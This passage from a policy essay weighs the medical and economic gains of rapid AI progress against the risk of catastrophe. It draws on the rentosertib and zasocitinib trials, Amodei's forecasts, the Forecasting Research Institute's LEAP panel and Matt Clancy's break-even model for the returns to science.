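The clearest case is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Doctors at PUMCH, a Beijing hospital, led a 12-week trial with 71 patients at 22 centres, according to the hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to MedPath's *AI-Discovered Drug Rentosertib Shows Promising Phase IIa Results for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. AJMC's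 *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that side effects were about as common in every group.

The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. The researchers split the 71 patients between a placebo and several doses, leaving few in each group, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether patients live longer. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of a phase 3 trial, the large final test, on 7 July. *AI Meets IPF*, a post about the earlier trial, describes AI drug discovery as a field still looking for "its first big win".

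A psoriasis pill called zasocitinib may be the first. In June 2026 it beat an approved rival, Bristol Myers Squibb's Sotyktu, in a head-to-head trial, according to trade press coverage by Gardner (2026), *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*. Awesome Capital's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (2026) reports that more than 35% of patients taking it had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. That headline calls the drug "AI-designed", but its manufacturer, Takeda, describes it simply as a next-generation inhibitor of the enzyme TYK2, and it is hard to tell from the label how much of the work software did.

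An analyst can learn little from either drug about the effects of a delay starting now. US regulators gave rentosertib a special status for rare diseases in February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT, so the molecule was developed without the current frontier models. Zasocitinib would also save almost no lives, because psoriasis rarely kills. It would make patients more comfortable, but only the improvement over drugs they can already get counts as a gain.

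### The steps that stay slow

Rentosertib took almost three and a half years to go from that special status to the start of its final trial. Even after a successful final trial, approval can take more than a year. AJMC (2025) reported zasocitinib's successful phase 3 results in December 2025, and the US decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is a 15-month wait under priority review, which is meant to be quick. Patients in other countries will have to wait for their own regulators to approve the drug, and then for someone to pay for it.

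AI can shorten parts of drug trials and review, for example by finding suitable patients or drafting applications. But a trial that must show an effect after a year of treatment takes at least a year. Suppose a drug needs three years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and review. If AI halves only the laboratory time, the drug takes 8.5 years instead of ten, or 15% less time.

Even when trials are slow, if a delay in AI progress moves the start of a useful drug's development from 2027 to 2028, patients get the drug a year late. That loss would come in the mid-2030s, and at a 3% discount rate a loss eight years away counts for about 79% of the same loss today. A faster trial system could bring forward every drug in development, whether or not AI designed it, and wouldn't need a new frontier model.

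### What Amodei claims

Some of the largest claims about medical gains come from the people who build AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He expected medicine to make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress within 5 to 10 years of such an AI's arrival. Financial Express' *‘AI could make humans live up to 150 years’* lists a fall of at least 95% in cancer cases and deaths among the results he hoped for. Amodei called his forecasts guesses and wrote that all of them could easily be wrong.

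Amodei thought then that this kind of AI could arrive as early as 2026. In September 2026 he still wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so his earliest date is still about 2031. On rentosertib's timetable, a drug designed today would only be starting its final trial in 2030. His forecast therefore requires much faster trials, or cures that are already far along. Fortune (2026) notes that he has been largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities but less so about their impact on the world, and G depends on that impact.

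The claimed benefit is so large that it can dominate a calculation even when heavily discounted. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If AI would otherwise cut that by 95%, a one-year delay would mean 9.5 million more deaths. An analyst who gives the forecast a 1% chance of coming true because of frontier progress would still add 95,000 expected deaths to G. Because the result depends so heavily on a probability that nobody can check, it is better to show the total with and without this term.

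Amodei himself wants to slow down. In the same September essay, he argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. His main worry is AI systems acting on their own, though he also lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism. In an interview, *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he described the trade-off as accepting 9% growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance". One percentage point of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, so this policy would be very expensive. Even 9% growth is well above the 5.3% that the median AI expert in Karger's survey forecast for the late 2040s, assuming rapid AI progress.

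A reader commenting on the interview cites a 2014 essay in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that material progress is limited and must eventually stop. If so, a slower economy eventually catches up, and the people who live through the slower years bear the loss from slowing down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects a full pause, partly because the benefits are so great. Anthropic's own slowdown has been modest so far. In *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Parekh (2026) reports a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If a year's delay across the industry costs $120 billion in the first year, a six-week delay would cost about $14 billion. It would cost much less if only one company waited, because its customers could go elsewhere.

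Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Multiplying the benefits lost in a one-year delay by ten would underestimate those lost in a ten-year delay. In the first year or two, firms would still be finding new uses for existing models, but those uses would gradually run out, so each further year of delay would lose more than the one before.

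### What 0.1% is worth

With so little evidence, it helps to know what a small improvement would be worth. About 63 million people die each year, and world output is roughly $120 trillion. The table shows the value of a 0.1% reduction in deaths and a 0.1% increase in output, each for one year. Its last two rows use a lower value per death averted, explained below.

| | Deaths 0.1% lower | Output 0.1% higher |
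|---|---|---|
| Direct gain | 63,000 deaths avoided | $120 billion |
| In dollars, at $10 million per death | $630 billion | $120 billion |
| In deaths, at $10 million per death | 63,000 | 12,000 |
| In dollars, at $1.7 million per death | about $105 billion | $120 billion |
| In deaths, at $1.7 million per death | 63,000 | about 72,000 |

At the usual US value of $10 million per life saved, the medical gain is worth five times as much as the economic one. But that value reflects what Americans would pay to reduce their risk of death, and average world income is about a sixth of theirs. Scaling the value in proportion to income gives $1.7 million, which makes the two gains almost equal. Whichever value the analyst picks, the comparison is fair only if the same value applies to the victims of an epidemic.

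The gain from saving the 63,000 people depends on how much longer they live. If each gets ten more years, the total is 630,000 years of life, worth $385 billion at the US health department's figure of $611,000 per year of life. If each gets only one more year, the gain is worth about $38 billion. A vaccine for children can therefore be worth more than ten times as much as a medicine for very old patients that saves the same number of lives.

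Confusing percentages with percentage points causes a much larger error. About 0.77% of the world's people die each year. Lowering that rate by 0.1% would save 63,000 lives, but lowering it by 0.1 percentage points, to 0.67%, would save more than 8 million.

### Where estimates of G go wrong

Estimates can easily overstate AI's medical benefits by crediting it with all medical progress. If death rates fall by 1% in a year and AI is responsible for a tenth of the fall, AI has avoided 63,000 deaths, whereas crediting it with the whole fall gives 630,000. Even a tenth may be too much, since another team might have found the same drug a year or two later without AI. For the same reason, when calculations use the value of a whole year of scientific progress for G, as some do, that value is better read as an upper bound.

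An estimate of the gains should weight each promised benefit by its probability. Rentosertib has passed a small trial, zasocitinib has passed large ones but has no approval yet, and the cure for most cancers is a forecast, so each should get a different weight. On the risk side, the estimate should likewise weight Righetti's conditional death toll by the probability that its condition is met.

Totals also don't show who gains. In the rapid scenario, Karger's economists expect the richest tenth of US households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023, and the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%. About 10 million of the lost jobs would be due to AI. In one economic model from their literature review, output grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. An extra $1,000 matters much more to a family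 living on $20,000 a year than to one living on $2 million, so $120 billion that goes mostly to shareholders improves fewer lives than the same sum spread widely. An epidemic would also reach poor countries, including places where few people could yet afford the new medicines.

G is too small because it omits the deaths that AI could prevent in natural epidemics. AI may help to detect epidemics early and to design vaccines and treatments, and Amodei argues in his November essay that AI systems will be among the best defences against misuse. Suppose better tools would cut deaths in any epidemic by a tenth. This would lower L by a tenth, but it would also raise G. If a natural epidemic that kills 2.5 million people occurs every 50 years, the average toll is 50,000 deaths a year, so the tools would save an average of 5,000 lives a year. A delay puts those lives at risk to the extent that the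 tools need new models. As with other medicines, the tools will save lives only once factories can make enough vaccine and clinics can deliver it.

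## Harms and gains forecast by the same panel

The estimates of harm so far come mostly from biologists and security specialists, and the estimates of gain mostly from economists. One group may simply be more pessimistic than the other. In the summer of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a single panel about both harms and gains, using the same descriptions of slow and rapid AI progress.

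### The panel and its scenarios

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, answers a new survey, called a wave, every month. Its experts are AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The project aims to map what these groups believe about AI and why, according to its introductory white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Their beliefs are fairly stable. Nine months after first asking about AI's importance in 2040, the institute repeated the question, and 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-point scale.

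The panel forecast harms in Wave 9 (May and June 2026) and gains in Wave 10 (June and July). Wave 10 appears to be the latest wave with published results.

The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, whether or not people use it. A capability counts only if AI costs no more than a human professional and is about as reliable. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. It can review research literature as well as a capable doctoral student, but it rarely solves hard research problems. Robots in some homes can slowly make coffee and load the dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cancer cures by itself.

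The panel expects much slower progress than the rapid scenario describes. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median forecast date is 2050, twenty years after the rapid scenario.

### The forecast harms

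The table shows the median forecasts for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The last column comes from the institute's dashboard of AI forecasters, as of 10 September 2026.

| By the end of | Experts, slow | Experts, no scenario | Experts, rapid | AI models, no scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
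| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes the rapid scenario as roughly five times as dangerous as the slow one. That is about right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the rapid scenario is more than twelve times as dangerous. Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever get this large, because some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first.

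The AI models' median forecast for 2050 is three times the experts' median, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The dashboard tracks only risks, so it has no matching forecasts of gains.

The panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that victims in the United States report to the FBI. These reached nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, and gives a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Many respondents expected deepfakes and personalised messages to drive the increase.

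At $10 million per death, the $24 billion difference is equivalent to 2,400 deaths, but it covers only reported losses in one country. If the $400 billion in worldwide losses that Lukosiute and colleagues estimated grew in the same proportions, rapid progress would add about $460 billion a year in losses by 2031. That is equivalent to 46,000 deaths, which is still small compared with the expected deaths from a catastrophe.

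### The forecast gains

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-designed treatments would cause much of the fall in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Several thought AI could help by making poor regions richer.

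That second route needs growth in poor countries, where the panel expects little extra growth. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects emerging and developing economies to grow by close to 6% in 2050, compared with 4.4% in 2025 and nearly 6% in the 2000s. Some respondents feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and block the usual path out of poverty. For advanced economies, the median forecast is 5%, compared with about 2% over the past two decades, and the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The 5% median is higher than the 3.5% that Karger's economists forecast for the United States in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

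US life expectancy, now 79, would reach 85 by 2100 in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid one. Many forecasters expected richer Americans to gain more.

The panel also predicted how much American chatbot users would demand, on average, to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users raise the average, and the $450 is mostly the value of existing tools, which people would keep during a delay.

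Forecasters expect life satisfaction to change very little. The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and most median forecasts for 2040 are around 5.5 to 5.6 in every scenario. This is a reason not to equate extra income with extra wellbeing. But respondents noted that the average barely moved during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic, so it probably wouldn't reflect large harms either.

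### Adding up the two waves

The calculations from here on are the author's, not the institute's. Rapid progress raises the median chance of a catastrophe by 2050 by 4 percentage points, from 1% to 5%. A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people, so the added risk comes to at least 33 million expected deaths. Spread over 24 years, that is about 1.4 million a year.

Rapid progress also prevents 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050. The two figures are of the same order of magnitude, even though these diseases cause only about 4% of the world's deaths.

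However, this comparison sets the expected deaths from catastrophe in an average year against the disease deaths avoided in the best year. The number of disease deaths avoided starts near zero, because the two scenarios barely differ at first. If it rises in a straight line to 1.15 million in 2050, the total by then is about 14 million. The expected deaths from catastrophe are therefore at least 2.4 times the disease deaths avoided.

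The risk covers every AI cause, including systems acting on their own, and the panel did not say how much of it comes from misuse. The next table uses two lower values for misuse's share of the risk.

| Misuse as a share of the added risk | Expected deaths by 2050 | Average per year | Relative to disease deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (all AI causes) | 33 million | 1.4 million | 2.4 times |
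| 50% | 17 million | 690,000 | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 3.3 million | 140,000 | a quarter |

The harms and gains balance when misuse makes up about 42% of the added risk. That share falls to 21% if the average catastrophe kills a fifth of humanity instead of a tenth. Conversely, if rapid progress also prevented about 2% of deaths from all other causes by 2050, the gain would double, and misuse would have to make up more than four-fifths of the added risk for the harms to match it.

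A longer horizon favours progress. Between 2050 and 2100 the gap in catastrophe risk widens by another 4 percentage points, which adds about 660,000 expected deaths a year. If each victim would have lived 40 more years, the loss is about 27 million years of life annually. If the gap in life expectancy grows steadily to ten years by 2100, it averages between six and seven years over the period. With about 3.6 million Americans born each year, that is a gain of about 24 million years of life for each year's births. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so even modest gains elsewhere would make the total gain larger than the loss. But the panel forecast life expectancy only for the United States, and forecasters doubted that all Americans would share the gains.

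Extra income could matter as much. Advanced economies produce roughly $70 trillion a year. If they grew at 5% instead of 2% for ten years, their output would be about a third higher, a gain equivalent to $23 trillion a year today. If preventing a death is valued at $10 million, that gain is worth as much as preventing 2.3 million deaths a year. However, the published summary gives no growth figure for the slow scenario, so some of this gain might happen without rapid progress.

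### How much of the risk is misuse

Wave 9 offers only indirect evidence on the misuse share. When asked what might cause a smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. But most cyberattacks are also misuse, and something that could kill 50 people may not be able to kill 800 million.

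In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated weapons and cyberattacks separately from AI systems that pursue unintended goals, but the results don't give a share either. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, reports that experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Those chances overlap, and the study's threshold for catastrophe is far lower than LEAP's.

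LEAP's question was about catastrophes directly caused by AI. Some respondents may therefore have excluded a pandemic in which a terrorist merely got advice from a chatbot, and counted it only in their forecasts for catastrophes from any cause.

Those forecasts don't suggest that much misuse is missing from the risk attributed to AI. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the AI share is roughly 30%, so a 2% risk from AI implies a total of about 7%. The risk not attributed to AI is around 5 percentage points in both scenarios. Either the experts expect rapid AI progress to have little effect on other catastrophes, or they expect extra misuse to cancel out the benefit of better defences.

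### Two worlds and a policy

All these subtractions use medians, which may come from different respondents. For AI's share of total risk, the institute calculated each person's ratio and then took the median. It could do the same for the difference between the slow and rapid scenarios. For any panelist who answered both waves, it could also directly compare added risk with lives saved.

Even perfectly accurate differences between the forecasts would not show the effect of slowing AI down, for the same reason that the virology forecasts could not isolate the effect of chatbots' advice. Rapid AI progress is more likely in a world with heavy investment and governments racing each other, and such a world might be richer and more dangerous for reasons that a delay would not change.

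Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes one remedy, which is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of conditions and compare the forecasts whose conditions differ only in the policy. Making that many forecasts would exhaust human panelists, but AI models could do it easily. However, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

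The gap between the scenarios is also much larger than one year of progress. If the gap is twenty years, and the harms and gains shrink in proportion, a one-year delay would avoid 1.7 million expected deaths from catastrophe by 2050 and lead to 700,000 more deaths from disease, so the ratio would still be 2.4. But the harms and gains might shrink very differently, because the first year of preparation could remove more risk than the tenth.

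### The dispute over the slow scenario

The comparison also depends on what counts as slow. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* objected that respondents had no option for stagnation or modest progress. Its writer feared that they would therefore treat a demanding scenario as the minimum. She noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect household robots comparable to those in the scenario until mid-2032. In a later comment on a forum post by titotal, she added that even an optimistic Wall Street analyst seemed to expect less progress than the slow scenario described.

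One of the LEAP report's authors replied in the comments, noting that such posts are not official positions of the institute. The author explained that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched their expectations, so those who expected less progress could still choose the slow one. The author added that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, that other LEAP questions allow for much weaker AI, and that some panelists even thought the slow scenario had already happened.

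The objection is now weaker for software. In May 2026 the research group METR found that an early version of Claude Mythos could complete tasks that take a person about three hours with 80% reliability. Such a model may well complete half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, at least if they are as tidy as METR's. The objection about robots still looks reasonable.

If the slow scenario does assume too much AI progress, the paired calculation understates both the added risk and the gains, and probably the gains more. Compared with a world in which AI adds no catastrophe risk, rapid progress would add at most 5 points by 2050 instead of 4, a quarter more. If deaths from the three diseases stayed at 2.5 million without further AI progress, rapid progress would save 2 million lives in 2050 instead of 1.15 million, nearly three-quarters more. This is an upper limit because those deaths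 would probably fall anyway.

The critics also found an error, which titotal explained in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The institute corrected its wording by December 2025.

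This error does not affect the paired calculation, because the forecasts of catastrophe and disease both assume that the scenario happens. It matters when an analyst multiplies those forecasts by the scenario's probability. At a probability of 23%, the 33 million expected deaths become 7.6 million, and the disease deaths avoided shrink in the same proportion. The true probability may be higher, since top forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

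A more serious worry is that the harm forecasts may depend on the format in which people answered. The forum post cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. The report's author replied that this is a known difficulty with very low probabilities, separate from the choice of scenarios, and that the institute is testing for such effects within LEAP. If the percentage format inflated the catastrophe forecasts even threefold, a much smaller effect than in the survey, the added risk would fall to 11 million expected deaths by 2050, fewer than the 14 million disease deaths avoided.

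## Finding the level of risk at which gains and losses balance

The comparison of LEAP's forecasts depended on how much of the danger comes from misuse, which nobody has measured. An analyst can avoid some disputes of this kind by estimating the gains first and then calculating the break-even risk. If every credible estimate of the risk is well below that level, the analyst doesn't need to know which estimate is right.

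The economist Matt Clancy, who ran the innovation policy programme at the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated this break-even level of risk in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023, revised 2024). He wanted to know whether speeding up science does more good than harm. His report weighs the benefits of all science, rather than of AI, against pandemics of genetically engineered pathogens. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that he left out AI risk because academic science isn't the main force behind AI. AI still matters to his argument because it could let one person do laboratory work that now takes a team.

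Clancy assumes that science will eventually enable small groups, or even individuals, to kill huge numbers of people with engineered organisms. He calls the period that follows the "time of perils". During this period, everyone faces an extra yearly probability, d, of dying in such a disaster. In his main model, the period ends only if the world changes beyond recognition. Pausing science for a year delays the start of the period by a year, so people spend about one year less in it.

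### A parent's choice

In the simplest version of the model, a parent can pause science for one year. Their child will be born just as the time of perils begins. If science continues, the child spends an extra year exposed to a risk of death, d. A child who dies loses a lifetime of wellbeing, U, and the grandchild, who would have had the same U, never exists. The expected loss from the year of science is therefore 2dU.

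Science takes decades to improve people's lives, so only the grandchild benefits. Higher income raises the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by a proportion x, and a longer life raises it by y. Costs and benefits are equal when

2dU = (x + y)U

which gives a break-even risk of

d* = (x + y) / 2 = (0.125% + 0.261%) / 2 = 0.19%

Clancy rounds this to 0.2% a year, or about 16 million deaths a year in today's population. The parent should pause science above that level and let it continue below it.

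A parent who also cares about great-grandchildren can tolerate more risk. The loss rises to 3dU and the benefit to 2(x + y)U, so d* becomes 0.26%. As the number of generations grows, d* approaches x + y, or 0.39%. This holds only if the benefits last, because if they fade, looking further ahead adds losses without adding benefits.

### Where the two percentages come from

US income per person grows by about 2% a year, and Clancy attributes half of that to better technology. He estimates that a one-year pause in science would eventually set technology back by a quarter of a year's progress, leaving income 0.25% lower in every later year. He chose the one-quarter figure by judgment, based on several clues. In a 1994 survey, research managers at large companies said that about 20% of their projects relied on public research. In 2018, 26% of US patents cited an academic paper directly, and roughly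 60% have a direct or indirect link to one.

He converts income into wellbeing using a scale on which a healthy year of life is worth 2 and income counts logarithmically, so a 1% raise is worth the same to everyone. Raising income by 0.25% adds 0.0025 to the year's value of 2, an increase of 0.125%.

World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by 0.338 years annually. Clancy credits science with 56% of the rise, counting half of the rise as a direct effect of science and an eighth of the other half as a result of science raising incomes. On this estimate, science accounts for 0.19 years of the annual rise, or 0.26% of 72.8.

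The health share is the less certain of the two. Clancy's sources attribute 68% to 80% of the fall in child deaths to "technical progress", but that label covers everything that income, education and the number of doctors do not explain. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be very surprised if the true figures were more than double or less than half of his. The simple break-even would then be between 0.1% and 0.4%.

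### The fuller model

Clancy's preferred model follows the whole world's population over centuries. It adds long lags, because discoveries take about 20 years to become technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world. An engineered pathogen could cross the world in weeks, so the dangers in the model start after 15 years, while the benefits start after 74.

The model also discounts the future by 2% a year. This is the yearly chance that the world changes so much that past trends no longer show what science would do, not a judgment that future people matter less. Clancy gets most of it (1.6 percentage points) from forecasts of transformative AI. After 74 years, there is only a 22% chance that the model still applies.

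In Clancy's preferred model, each gain in life expectancy is harder to achieve than the last, and births stay constant. He gives its break-even risk as 0.12%, although his table of results has 0.13%. A simpler version, in which science permanently speeds up population growth, gives 0.15%. The calculations below use 0.12%, the most cautious of the three. That is 9.8 million deaths a year, close to the 10 million excess deaths that The Economist attributed to COVID-19 in 2021. A year of science would be worth having unless engineered pandemics killed about that many people every year.

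### How the forecasts compare

Clancy takes his estimates of d from the 2022 forecasting tournament. He works out what the forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply about the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. With his choice of dates, that chance rises from 0.04% to 0.08% around 2038 in the superforecasters' forecasts, and from 0.18% to 0.58% around 2037 in the biorisk experts'. He then assumes an average death toll of 2% of humanity for pandemics that kill between 1% and 10%, and 20% for those that kill more without causing extinction.

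| | Added yearly risk of death | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 170,000 |
| Biorisk experts | 0.0385% | 3.2 million |
| Break-even, preferred model | 0.12% | 9.8 million |
| Break-even, parent's choice | 0.19% | 16 million |

The break-even risk is 57 times the superforecasters' figure and about three times the experts'. A threefold margin is not large when the estimate comes from 14 specialists, but the experts' figure would stay below the break-even risk under some much harsher assumptions. If the smaller pandemics killed 5% of humanity instead of 2%, and the larger ones 50% instead of 20%, the experts' figure would rise to about 0.06%, half the break-even risk.

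More than half of the experts' 0.0385% comes from their small probability of human extinction. So far the model has counted each of those deaths like any other, as the loss of the rest of one person's life. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

### Adding extinction

To include that loss, Clancy adds a term to the calculation. In simplified form, the net value of a year of science is

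B − dₓ × F

- B is the benefit of the year of science after subtracting ordinary pandemic deaths.
- dₓ is the yearly probability of extinction during the time of perils.
- F is the value of the long-run future, meaning everything that happens after the world has changed too much for past trends to be a guide.

His exact formula also multiplies the last term by the chance that humanity survives until that change, which is about 99% or higher at the risk levels considered below.

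He measures value in world-years, where one world-year is a year of wellbeing for everyone now alive. On the superforecasters' figures, B is about 0.03 world-years, or 11 extra days of life for everyone on Earth, and the yearly extinction risk is 0.00016%, or 1 in 625,000. Dividing 0.03 by that risk gives about 19,000, so a pause in science is worthwhile only if the long-run future is worth more than 19,000 world-years.

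The experts put the extinction risk at 0.0229% a year, or 1 in 4,375, which is about 140 times the lower estimate. At that risk, the break-even value of the future falls to 95 world-years. (The simpler population model gives 91,000 world-years for the lower estimate and 472 for the experts'.) Someone who accepts the experts' figure and expects civilisation to last several more centuries should therefore want to slow science down.

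| Whose extinction risk | Yearly risk | Future must be worth more than | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.00016% | 19,000 world-years | 0.05% a year |
| Biorisk experts | 0.0229% | 95 world-years | 1.4% a year |

The last column gives the discount rate at which a future like our own, with incomes growing by 1% a year, would have exactly that value. Anyone who uses a lower rate should prefer the pause. US government guidance from 2023 recommended a rate of 1.1% for the longest-run effects, which would favour a pause under the experts' estimate of the risk but not under the superforecasters'.

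Forecasts cannot settle how much the future is worth. Clancy cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects a population of around 10 billion to last for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If people were on average ten times as rich as today, each year would count for about 2.2 world-years, and 19,000 world-years would take fewer than 9,000 years to accumulate. Someone who gives humanity a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy, with a billion times today's population for a billion years, gets an expected value of a million world-years from that possibility alone, and so would find even the superforecasters' tiny risk too high.

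### Why Clancy still favours faster science

Clancy thinks there is about a three-in-four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth on extinction. One of his reasons is that the tournament participants who best predicted each other's forecasts were less worried. Among superforecasters, the best fifth gave human extinction from any cause a 0.4% chance by 2100, and the worst fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the less worried forecasters understood the arguments on both sides better. But someone whose views are typical will find it easier to guess what others think, whether or not those views are correct.

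He also suspects that the more worried forecasters are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a 0.14% chance of a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The least concerned third gave 0.01%. AI shouldn't make asteroids more dangerous, so this gap is better evidence of bias, although it doesn't show which group is biased. Clancy thinks it more likely that pessimists become experts on catastrophe than that optimists win forecasting tournaments.

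His third reason is the experts' past record. In a study published in 2014, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their central estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and one happened. This is very weak evidence, because even if the true expected number had been 2.75, the chance of seeing one attack or none would have been about one in four.

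Even if the experts are right about the danger, Clancy sees two ways in which faster science might not make extinction more likely. The necessary discoveries may already be in the published literature, so that pausing science comes too late. Or faster science might bring the defences that end the time of perils sooner. He gives each an even chance, which leaves

25% × 50% × 50% = about 6%

as the probability that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

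A 6% chance matters when the stakes are this high. Multiplying it by the experts' extinction risk gives an average risk of about 0.0014% a year, which lowers the break-even value of the future from 19,000 world-years to about 2,100. There is another 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science reduces the danger. If that reduction were as large as the increase in the bad cases, the two would cancel. Clancy declines to do such a calculation because he distrusts models this far from historical experience.

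He concludes that governments and funders should speed up science and reduce its dangers as separate goals, each with its own policies. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He compares his position to wanting both economic growth and subsidies for clean energy.

### From all of science to frontier AI

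The adaptation to AI that follows is the author's own arithmetic, not Clancy's. It sets extinction aside at first. If a year of all science justifies up to 9.8 million added deaths a year, then a year of frontier AI progress that yields 1% of the same benefits justifies up to 98,000. The share it must yield is therefore

required share = added deaths a year ÷ 9.8 million

Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths if AI has crossed both of his capability thresholds, which gives a required share of 0.12%. This share equals the break-even risk only by coincidence. The table repeats the calculation for his higher figures and shows what each share would mean in practice. For comparison, a full year of science adds 69 days to the average life and 0.25% to income.

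| Added deaths a year | Source of the figure | Required share | Gain in life expectancy and permanent gain in income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Righetti's central estimate | 0.12% | 2 hours and 0.0003% |
| 22,500 | The same, using mean deaths per epidemic | 0.23% | 4 hours and 0.0006% |
| 48,000 | AI also helps attackers find new pathogens | 0.5% | 8 hours and 0.001% |
| 303,000 | Top of the 90% range, central scenario | 3% | 2 days and 0.008% |
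| 982,000 | Top of the 90% range, new pathogens | 10% | 7 days and 0.025% |

Each figure subtracts the 2,000 deaths in Righetti's baseline, a crude correction for the two figures at the top of their ranges. The LEAP panel's forecasts imply a higher number, about 1.4 million deaths a year from all AI-caused catastrophes. That would require a share of 14%, or 1.4% if misuse makes up a tenth of the risk.

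The first three shares look easy to reach. A test of the others can start from the lowest productivity estimate, Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year, and assume that a one-year delay leaves income 0.07% lower for ten years before it catches up. With Clancy's 2% discount, the loss adds up to about 0.6% of one year's income. Pausing science for a year lowers income by 0.25% permanently, but only after 74 years, and with the same discount that loss adds up to about 2.7% of one year's income. AI would therefore yield roughly 23% of science's income gains. Income accounts for a little over half of science's total benefit in Clancy's preferred model, so AI would yield about 13% of the total even if it brought no medical gains.

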